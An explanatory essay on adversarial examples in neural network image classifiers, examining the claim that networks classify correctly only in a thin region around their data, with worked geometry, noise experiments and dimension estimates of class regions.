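# Thin regions of correct classification in neural network input spaces, and what they mean for testing

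## The space of possible inputs and the claim about it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers tune those numbers on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Then they run the network on a test set, which contains labelled examples not used in the tuning, and report the share it classifies correctly.

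The same network also labels every other picture of the right size, including vast numbers that no camera will ever produce. In 2014 three researchers at Google claimed that nearly all of those labels are wrong, and that networks are right only in a thin region around the data. If so, a good test result applies to very few of the inputs a network can receive. Evaluating the claim requires a few terms from geometry and probability, and a rough idea of how many possible pictures there are.

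### Counting the images

The input space of a classifier is the set of all inputs in the format it accepts. One common small format is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image has 3,072 values, each at one of 256 levels. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A photo of a frog shrunk to this size is one such point, and so is a square of coloured static.

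There are 256³⁰⁷² of these images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman round the figure to 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ and compare it with the roughly 10¹¹ frames a person sees in a hundred years. In *Big Data*, a set of lecture slides on computer vision, Hays estimates that all of humanity has seen about 10²⁰ images and that the universe contains about 10⁸⁸ photons. CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small photos in ten classes of animals and vehicles, has a test set of 10,000 images, or about one in every 10⁷³⁹⁴ possible images.

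The number of possible images alone proves little. A program that reports whether an image is brighter on average than mid-grey is right on all 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them, and nobody needs to test more than a handful, because anyone can read the rule and see that it works. A trained network has no such readable rule. Its parameters are fitted to examples, and the fit directly constrains its answers only on those examples. On all other inputs, its answers depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

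### Where ordinary images lie

Most images in the space look like static. Choosing all 3,072 values at random almost never produces a recognisable picture, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in a photo but not in static.

The data distribution is how probable each input is in the setting that supplied the training and test data. Torralba and colleagues collected 79 million small images through web search engines and noted that objects in web images tend to be centred and fairly large. Under that distribution, a centred frog is likely, a frog half cut off by the corner of the image is unlikely, and static is extremely rare. Static is therefore an off-distribution input, meaning one that is very improbable or impossible under the data distribution. As Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples*, machine learning theory normally assumes that training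 and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Test accuracy then estimates accuracy on further draws from that distribution, but not on the rest of the input space.

Suppose a camera films a turning truck as the light fades. Thousands of pixel values change from frame to frame, but they change together, so a few numbers, such as the angle and the brightness, are enough to describe the whole sequence. Researchers think that naturally occurring images in general lie on or near a surface of this kind, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Nobody has an equation for the surface of all truck photos, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the manifold's dimension for single classes of CIFAR-10 and got about 10 by one method and about 20 by another.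 The second method tends to give low estimates when there are few samples, so the true dimension may be higher.

Codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the data manifold. Using the estimate of 20 for the manifold, the codimension for small photos is about 3,050. This means a photo of a truck can be changed in about 20 independent ways that produce another natural photo of a truck, and in about 3,050 that move it off the manifold, for instance by adding a faint speckle. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that high codimension is a main reason why networks are so easy to fool.

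### Errors and margins

The error set of a classifier is the set of all inputs it misclassifies, such as a photo of a fluffy dog that it labels "cat". *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in studying how a network's error rate relates to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. One can measure the size of an error set by the share of the input space it fills or by the probability that a draw from the data distribution lands in it. A test measures only the probability. An error set could fill almost the entire input space and still have a probability of 1 per cent, as long as ordinary photos rarely fall inside it.

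An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model err, usually by slightly changing an input the model classifies correctly. For example, a network might label a photo of a dog "ostrich" after a change too faint to see. A rubbish input is one that a person would assign to none of the classes, such as static given to a network whose only classes are animals and vehicles.

The margin of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the classifier's answer becomes wrong. If a photo of a cat keeps its correct label under every change smaller than some size, and loses it under one particular change of exactly that size, that size is the margin. Serban and colleagues give the usual formula, for a classifier f and an input x:

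ρ(f, x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The formula finds where the network's answer changes. If the original image was classified correctly, the new answer is wrong, provided the change is too small to turn a cat into something else. The exact margin of a neural network is hard to compute. It is no larger than the change used in any successful attack, but it may still be small when an attack fails.

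Researchers often scale each value to run from 0 to 1 and then measure distance as either the largest change to any single value or the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. A common limit on attacks against CIFAR-10 is 8 of the 256 levels per value, or 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Two images of pure static are much further apart, at about 22.6, the square root of the expected squared distance of 512 that Salvatore and colleagues give.

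### Where the claim comes from

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported and named adversarial examples in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l while keeping every value of x + r within the permitted range. An optimisation program found approximate solutions for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photos until AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels.

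The same networks did well on ordinary tests. Two small networks for handwritten digits misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of test digits, yet chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced their accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in improbable "pockets", spread through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a real number picked at random is practically never rational. Similarly, every image would have an error close by that random noise almost never hits. They offered this as a possibility and said that they did not know how often such errors occur.

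A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected Szegedy's earlier suggestion that the errors lie in pockets. They took one image of a handwritten 4, moved it step by step along a straight line chosen to raise the network's error, and plotted the scores of all ten digits. The correct label scored highest only on a short stretch of the line. Beyond it, the wrong labels held steady over a wide range, which suggested broad regions of error. They attributed these regions to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

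In the caption to that plot, they made the general claim that correct classifications occur only on a thin manifold where the data occur, and that most of the space consists of adversarial examples and rubbish. They repeated the point in the last sentence of the appendix, after some trials with random noise, writing that a randomly selected input is overwhelmingly likely to be processed incorrectly and that the models behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

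One line through one digit and a few batches of noise are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the appendix qualifies it with "it appears". The caption also refers to ℝⁿ, the set of all lists of n real numbers, most of which are not images because they contain values darker than black or brighter than white. The claim matters more for the actual input space, where every point is an image that someone could feed to the network.

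### Three statements in one

The claim combines three statements that can be true or false separately:

- The network gives wrong answers on most of the input space.
- The region where it answers correctly is thin.
- Errors surround that region.

Whether the network is wrong on most of the input space depends on what counts as wrong. Nearly all of the space is rubbish input, such as static. If every label is wrong for rubbish, a classifier that must pick one of ten labels, with no "none of these" option, is wrong nearly everywhere, however well it was trained. A person who had to choose from the same labels would do no better. If rubbish instead has no right or wrong label, almost all of these errors disappear. Both conclusions apply to any classifier of this kind, not only to neural networks.

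Goodfellow and colleagues used a more substantive standard. A network usually produces a probability for each class, and they counted an error whenever any class received more than 0.5 on a rubbish input. They wanted a nearly even spread, about 0.1 for each of ten classes. A network can pass or fail by that standard, so experiments can settle the claim. The threshold is still a choice, and so is the decision to demand anything of a network on inputs its users will never send it, which depends on what counts as a valid input for the task.

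Salvatore and colleagues recently restated the claim in terms of the perceptual manifold of a class, using a stricter confidence threshold. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with confidence normally above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimate its effective dimension at about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for natural photos. This figure measures how evenly their sample images spread over the available directions. It is weaker evidence of how much of the space the set fills, because each sample began as random noise, which already spreads over all directions.

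The region of correct answers normally has the full dimension of the input space, so it is not a "thin manifold" in the literal sense of a surface with no thickness. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so if "truck" clearly has the highest score at one image, it also has the highest score at every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make the corresponding point about the data manifold: the tube of all points within a small distance of it has the same dimension as the whole space, even though the manifold itself has a lower dimension.

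The share of the input space that a network classifies correctly doesn't show how thin the correct regions are either. A network could have wide margins around every photo ever taken and still be right on only a negligible fraction of all images. If every value in one photo can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² possible images, about 10³⁷⁸⁰, but they make up only one part in 10³⁶¹⁸ of the input space. If the values can move by up to 27 levels, the share is still only about one part in 10²⁰⁵².

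So "thin" has to mean that the margin is small compared with the distances between ordinary inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one value, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. The paper also proves that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and still does so after any change smaller than r, because an image moved by less than r is still nearer to its own class than to any other. If the benchmark's images are representative of those outside it, CIFAR-10 would allow margins of about 0.106, or 27 levels, so a network that fails at 0.031 has a much smaller margin than the data permit.

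A thin region need not have errors on every side. Like a sheet of paper, it can be thin in one direction and extend far in the others. The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues seem to fit this shape roughly, since a small chosen change caused an error every time, while much larger random changes often did no harm. "Errors surround it" may mean that a short step in some direction reaches an error, or that a short step in almost any direction does. The line through the handwritten 4 supports only the first, weaker reading, because Goodfellow and colleagues chose its direction to cause errors.

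A network may also have low confidence in its answers outside the region. The 2014 paper includes a radial basis function network, a type that gives high confidence only near points it has learned. It mislabelled 55.4 per cent of adversarially altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. By the 0.5 standard, such a network can have a thin region of correct answers with almost no errors around it.

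## What networks do with inputs far from their training data

Most neural networks tend to become more confident the further an input lies from their training data, because of the simple arithmetic inside them. An exception is the radial basis function network, which becomes less confident as an input moves away from the points it has learned.

### Why confidence grows with distance

The usual building block of a network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. If the total is negative, it passes on zero. For any given image, some units are active and the rest are silent, and a small enough change to the image usually leaves that pattern as it was. As long as the pattern holds, the whole network reduces to one linear formula per class:

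f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Here f_k is the score of class k, a_k is a constant, and v_k · x is the sum of the image's values, each multiplied by its own weight. A different pattern of active units gives different weights and constants. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own formulas.

Now take an image x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The inputs αx travel outwards from the all-black image along a straight ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because each region is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With only finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must end up in one of them for good. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and l is

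α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The second part is fixed, and the first grows in proportion to α. As α increases, the class with the largest v_k · x eventually has the largest output, and the gap between it and every other class grows without limit.

Softmax, the last step of most classifiers, turns the scores f_k into probabilities by the rule p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)), where K is the number of classes. Only the gaps between scores affect the result. If one of ten classes leads the other nine by 2, it gets a probability of 45 per cent. A lead of 5 gives 94 per cent, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96 per cent. So as the scores grow linearly and the lead widens, the leading class's probability quickly approaches 100 per cent.

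Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. The proof excludes the negligible share of rays on which two classes tie exactly. It also assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. The result covers convolutions, pooling and skip connections, the other common parts of image networks, because they are also piecewise linear. It does not cover networks with other kinds of operation, such as the attention layers of transformers. Confidence still tends to 1, though more slowly, when all the scores are divided by a constant before the softmax, which is a standard way to reduce overconfidence.

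A radial basis function (RBF) unit instead responds to the distance between the input x and the unit's centre c. Its output, e^(−γ‖x − c‖²), is 1 when x equals c and falls towards zero as x moves away in any direction. Far from all the centres, every unit outputs almost zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and gave a formula for how far away the input must be.

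Few engineers use RBF units for images, because a digit shifted sideways by a few pixels is far from the original in pixel distance, and a unit centred on the original hardly responds to it. Goodfellow and colleagues described linear and RBF units as different points on one trade-off. A linear unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary, which helps it with new photos but also makes it respond to meaningless images. An RBF unit avoids that mistake but fails to respond to many real images too. Goodfellow's team tried to build deeper networks with enough of the RBF behaviour to resist attack, and every one of them fitted even its training data badly.

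### Tests with random noise

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but the space of images is bounded. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no 32 by 32 colour image is more than a Euclidean distance of about 55 from the all-black image. Only experiments can show how confident networks are within these bounds.

The oldest experiments are the noise trials in the appendix of the 2014 paper. Goodfellow and colleagues gave classifiers of handwritten digits 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, each made of 784 values drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 similar samples. As before, they counted a probability above 0.5 for any class as an error.

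| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no output per digit | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | Digits | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so a maxout network is piecewise linear like a ReLU network. Softmax regression is a single linear layer followed by softmax. The table therefore fits the theory, since all the models built from linear parts produced confident classifications of noise and the RBF network produced none.

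The digit results support the claim about ℝⁿ but don't settle whether it holds for the input space itself. Pixel values in that dataset run from 0 to 1, and only about a third of the values drawn from this bell curve fall in that range, so almost none of the 10,000 samples was a displayable image.

Hein and colleagues later tested noise within the permitted range. They took uniform noise and training photos with shuffled pixels, blurred them slightly, and stretched the contrast. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network gave its top class a mean probability of 0.83 on these images, compared with 0.95 on real test photos. The figure was 0.72 for a network trained on photographed house numbers and 0.46 for one trained on handwritten digits. Networks are often overconfident on noise, but the amount varies widely.

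Confidence varied much less when Hein and colleagues searched around the noise. They changed each value by up to 0.3 in whatever way raised confidence most, and mean confidence rose to 1.000 for every normally trained network. They also multiplied uniform noise by a growing factor, as in the theorem, until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs were too bright to be images, so the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, and at least 98.7 per cent of the results still received more than 95 per cent confidence. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88 per cent of the values at their maximum, so the results are real images, but they are nearly white, close to one corner of the input space and far from typical static.

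Networks also assign noise to some classes more often than others. In the 2014 trials, 45.3 per cent of the maxout network's errors on digit-sized noise were 5s and none were 8s. The CIFAR-10 network called about half of its errors frogs and none of them airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues could often get a chosen class by moving a noise sample one small step along the gradient of that class's probability, which is the direction that raises the probability fastest. This worked every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7 per cent of the time for airplanes, and 75.3 per cent of the time on average. So although the airplane region contained hardly any noise, about a quarter of the noise samples were within one small step of it.

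That finding was partly a reply to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had published in the same month. They used an evolutionary search, run for tens of thousands of generations, to produce "fooling images" that people cannot recognise but networks label with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the elaborate geometric patterns in these images came from the search method, since plain noise and a gradient step also produced fooling images. They acknowledged that the larger ImageNet dataset might need the more elaborate search.

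Training can remove the simplest of these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, with no loss on ordinary digits, but it still made errors on noise moved by one gradient step. Hein and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their network, trained for low confidence on noise, gave noise an even 0.100 per class, but the point of highest confidence near each noise image still received 0.985. Training on those points reduced the figure to 0.112, and the network did slightly better on real photos than before. Training can therefore prevent high confidence on noise within the range of real images, but it has to search for the points where it occurs.

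### Measuring the region of a class

Noise trials sample a network's answers at scattered points, but Salvatore and colleagues tried to describe the whole perceptual manifold of a class c, the set of images x for which the network's probability p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. To sample it, they started from an image of uniform noise and moved it in small steps along the gradient of log p(c | x), clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They stopped when the probability passed 0.9, and repeated this from new noise up to a million times.

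They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. For images with D values, the participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along another:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The value of d is D when the variance is the same in all directions, and 1 when it all lies in one direction. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give a d of 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second direction adds little.

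The two-nearest-neighbour method is more local. It uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For points spread over a surface of dimension d, the share of ratios below μ is 1 − μ^(−d), and fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d. The median ratio is 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface but only 1.0014 in 500 dimensions, because nearly all neighbours are about equally far away.

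The reported figures of 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 10 for natural photos are both participation ratios. The neighbour method, which underestimates high dimensions, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photos. The gap was wider on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values in the usual format. With the threshold lowered to 0.8, the estimates were over 130,000 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for natural photos.

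Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP gives no class probabilities, so they measured the set of images whose similarity to a caption exceeded 0.6 on a scale with a maximum of 1. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio exceeded 135,000. They also tested a caption of random letters as a control, and its participation ratio was statistically indistinguishable from those of the real captions. All the sampled images looked like noise.

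They argue that these dimensions explain adversarial examples, because a set that spreads over nearly every direction must pass close to every image. Their model of this is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of dimension d, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. They derive the expected squared distance from a random point to it as roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first part comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

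If the argument is right, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under strong attack, ranged from 0 to over 70 per cent. As robust accuracy rose, the estimated dimension of the region fell and its distance from random noise grew. The most robust networks still averaged a participation ratio of about 250, but in some of their lowest-scoring classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, sampling that started from noise produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses.

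### How far the dimension figures can be trusted

Salvatore and colleagues started from uniform noise, which has a true participation ratio of 3,072, the highest possible. For the standard networks, the samples moved only a very short distance before reaching the threshold, so they kept nearly all the spread of that noise, whatever the shape of the region around them.

One can work out what pure noise would have scored. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that a participation ratio computed from too few samples comes out too low. When the data include every pixel, their approximate rule becomes

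1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value)

A million noise images would score about 3,063 in the CIFAR-10 format and about 130,800 in the ImageNet format. Salvatore and colleagues reported about 3,060 and over 130,000 for standard networks, as expected if the networks had barely changed the noise. The CLIP figure is a few per cent higher than this rule allows for a million independent samples, so either the sample was larger or the rule is slightly inaccurate for CLIP. The random-letter caption's score is also consistent with the noise barely changing, since every caption started from the same noise.

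A different starting point could give a very different answer. Suppose the sampling began from images of a single plain colour, which differ in only three numbers. If each step follows the gradient exactly, with no added randomness, the end points can vary in at most three independent ways. They would lie in the same region, but it would seem to have at most three dimensions. The nearest-neighbour method also depends on the starting images, because a short move hardly changes the distances between noise images.

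So the high figures mainly show that a standard network's region for each class comes very close to almost every noise image, as the 2014 trials with one gradient step had already suggested. Salvatore and colleagues also found that distances from natural photos closely track those from noise and are slightly shorter. But the closeness of these regions makes the comparison across the 18 networks weaker evidence that dimension is the cause. The farther the noise samples have to travel to reach the region, the more of their initial spread they lose, and the lower the estimated dimension. The dimension estimate and the distance may both be measuring how far the noise had to move.

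Dimension is also a poor guide to volume. Halving the width of a 3,072-dimensional region in every direction divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵ but leaves its dimension unchanged. An image cannot have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the regions for ten classes do not overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth. Salvatore and colleagues' statement that a region of 3,060 dimensions "fills up nearly all of image space" therefore cannot be literally true of ten classes at once.

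Salvatore and colleagues' own formula also shows that a high-dimensional region need not be close to most points. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 has the highest possible participation ratio, but its expected squared distance from a random point is about 468, hardly less than the 512 between two random points. The ellipsoids in their simulation come close to everything because they are large as well as high-dimensional, with radii between 6 and 30. They chose these radii to match the volume of the network's region, which they had estimated by treating the region as an ellipsoid.

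The human side of the comparison also has a problem, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs in a dataset, while the network's figure describes everything it would accept. The matching set for people would be every image they would confidently call a truck, including drawings, oddly coloured trucks and speckled photos. A clear truck photo still looks like a truck after small, independent changes to all 3,072 of its values, so this set also has the full dimension of the input space. Its participation ratio would depend on which members were sampled. Adding independent noise with as much variance as the photos themselves would raise a ratio of 10 to about 40.

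The measured regions also depend on the threshold. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give only 60 to 70 per cent confidence to test photos that they classify correctly, so a cut-off of 0.9 excludes many ordinary photos from those networks' regions. For CLIP, a typical cat photo scores about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The required similarity is twice the cat photo's score, so the region measured for CLIP leaves out typical photos of its own subject.

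An earlier study by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, avoids some of these difficulties by using slices to measure the dimension of class regions. Two random lines in a room almost never meet, but a line and a plane usually do, because their dimensions add up to 3. Similarly, a random flat slice of dimension d through a D-dimensional space should reliably hit a region once d plus the region's dimension reaches D. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues took random slices through training images from other classes, searched each slice for a point that the network assigned to the target class, and recorded how large d had to be. Fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so by this estimate each class region has more than 3,000 dimensions in an input space of 3,072.

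These searches began at photos, so starting from noise cannot explain the result. But a slice hits a nearby or wide region more easily than a small, distant one, so this measure too depends on distance and size as well as dimension. The slices also extend beyond the range of real images. Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those that coped better with corrupted images, had higher-dimensional regions, which is the opposite of the trend in the 2026 study. Both trends could be right, because resistance to corruption and resistance to deliberate attack are different properties. Together, though, the two results rule out a simple rule that better networks have lower-dimensional regions.

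### The shape of class regions

The available evidence suggests that the "cat" region is one connected piece rather than many scattered specks, even if almost every noise image has a bit of it nearby.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between images that a network puts in the same class. Their method draws a straight line between two images and checks points along it. If the line leaves the class, the method moves the line's midpoint back into the class by the smallest change it can find, then repeats the process on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three cases on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In the first, both images were ordinary photos with the same label. In the second, one was a photo of something else, altered until the network gave it that label. In the third, one was random noise altered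 in the same way. They found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight.

The third case bears directly on the claim that errors surround the correct region. It means that one can change a photo of a puma step by step into something that looks like static while the network keeps labeling it "puma". The label becomes wrong at some point, but because it never changes, no boundary in that direction separates the network's correct answers from its answers to meaningless images.

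The regions are connected but not convex. About 80 per cent of random mixtures of two images from a class kept that class's label, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

A connected region can still have holes, as a ring does. A loop around the ring's hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for such holes. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every checked point kept the label, moving any that lost it back into the class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers.

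This success is informative because their method can fail. It did not close loops around a hole they had built into an artificial region when the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution of half a grey level per pixel. In untrained networks, whose scores they had adjusted so that more than one class appeared, it closed only 877 of 1,520 loops, compared with all 2,000 in trained networks of the same design. The method checks separate points rather than the whole surface, and some of those points may lie outside the permitted pixel range. It could have missed smaller holes or holes away from the tested loops.

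The results in Fort's *Multi-attacks* (2023) seem hard to reconcile with each class occupying one simple region of input space. Fort looked for a single pattern that, when added to many images, makes the classifier assign each image its own randomly chosen class. With an ImageNet classifier and images of 224 by 224 pixels, he used ordinary gradient search to find such patterns for batches of up to about 160 images. Starting from noise instead of photos made no visible difference. The changes were mostly larger than the usual attack limit of 8 levels.

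From this, Fort estimated how many patches of confident classification surround an image. Suppose a random change moves each image into a patch that is equally likely to have any of C labels. The chance that n images all get their chosen labels is then (1/C)ⁿ, so there must be about Cⁿ patches for a successful change to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is about 10³⁰⁰ patches.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labels behave like independent random draws. A simpler possibility is that the network responds to small changes in a roughly linear way, with different weights around each image. Redirecting 100 images would then mean satisfying 100 sets of linear conditions with 150,528 adjustable values, which can be possible without 10³⁰⁰ separate patches. Even if that many patches exist, they need not be separate regions. Patches that look distinct from one image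 may join up further out, like the fingers of a hand, which would agree with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found.

In another of Fort's examples, he found a pattern that made the network label a photo of a merganser, a kind of duck, as a "nematode" whether he added the pattern once or any number of times up to 60. The label held up to about 160 times without further adjustment to the pattern. The linear formulas predict this behaviour, which resembles the wide, stable stretches of error along the line through the handwritten 4 in the 2014 example.

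That line showed errors in one chosen direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, counted how many such directions there are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on for about 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and along random mixtures of the directions it was usually only a little greater than along the directions themselves. The changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction with a normally trained network, but at about the twentieth with a network trained on attacked images.

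Paiton and colleagues could report distances only where the boundary lay within the permitted pixel range, which was true of at least 40 per cent of the mixtures for the normal network. Even so, they found errors a short distance away throughout much of a block of about 50 dimensions around an ordinary photo, which is a much stronger result than finding them along a single line. It is still far from showing that errors lie in almost every direction, because a random change puts, on average, only about 1.6 per cent of its squared length into any given 50 of the 3,072 dimensions.

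## Why errors lie close to correctly classified inputs

Random changes to a photo rarely alter a network's answer, but much smaller changes nearly always do if they are chosen to cause an error. Some researchers think the cause is how networks are built and trained, while others think high-dimensional geometry makes errors close to correctly classified inputs unavoidable for any classifier.

### Many small changes add up

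Digital images that store brightness in 256 levels lose any difference smaller than one level. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should therefore ignore changes that small, even if they affect every pixel. They showed why a linear classifier may fail to do so.

Suppose a class score is w · x, the sum of the n image values, each multiplied by its own weight. Adding a change η to the image gives

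w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If no value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each value then adds ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the whole score rises by

εmn

The limit on each value is the same for small and large images, but the total shift grows with the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With the usual attack limit of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.05, the score shifts by about 4.8. In a two-class problem, that is enough to erase a lead corresponding to more than 99 per cent confidence. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about εm√n, or 0.09, which is 55 times smaller.

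A deep network is not linear overall, but Goodfellow's team suspected that it is close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method changes the image by

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each image value on the loss, and the sign function keeps only whether that effect is positive or negative. Computing the change takes a single pass back through the network.

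With ε at 0.25, this one step raised the error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9 per cent for softmax regression and 89.4 per cent for a maxout network. The maxout network's mean confidence in its mistakes was 97.6 per cent. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them. At an ε of 0.1, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15 per cent of images. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the step is exactly the most damaging change of its size, and it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

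The success of a single straight step is good evidence that networks behave almost linearly near ordinary images. It doesn't show that high dimension alone causes the errors, because εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average size of the weights stays fixed. If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the input has four times as many values, but a linear classifier can produce the same scores with weights a quarter of the size, and εmn stays the same. Extra dimensions therefore do harm only if training fails to shrink the weights to match. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that resists these attacks, though training may not find it.

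Adding random noise to training inputs does little to expose nearby errors, because the noise's effects on the network's score mostly cancel out. Maxout networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of digits deliberately altered to cause errors, about as many as without this training.

### What errors in noise imply

The same cancellation explains how errors can be very close to a photo yet rare in random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out how the distance to the nearest error is related to the error rate in noise when the boundary is flat.

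Take a correctly classified photo and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. Suppose the error set is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the photo. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension of the image, and the classifier errs when it exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

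d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies at a σ of 0.1, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. A random change of that length causes an error only 1 time in 100, even though a change of 0.23 directly towards the boundary is enough to cause one. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of about 0.17 and would usually stop short of the boundary. A single flat boundary is enough to produce the pattern that Szegedy and colleagues saw, which they had suggested came from errors in tiny scattered pockets.

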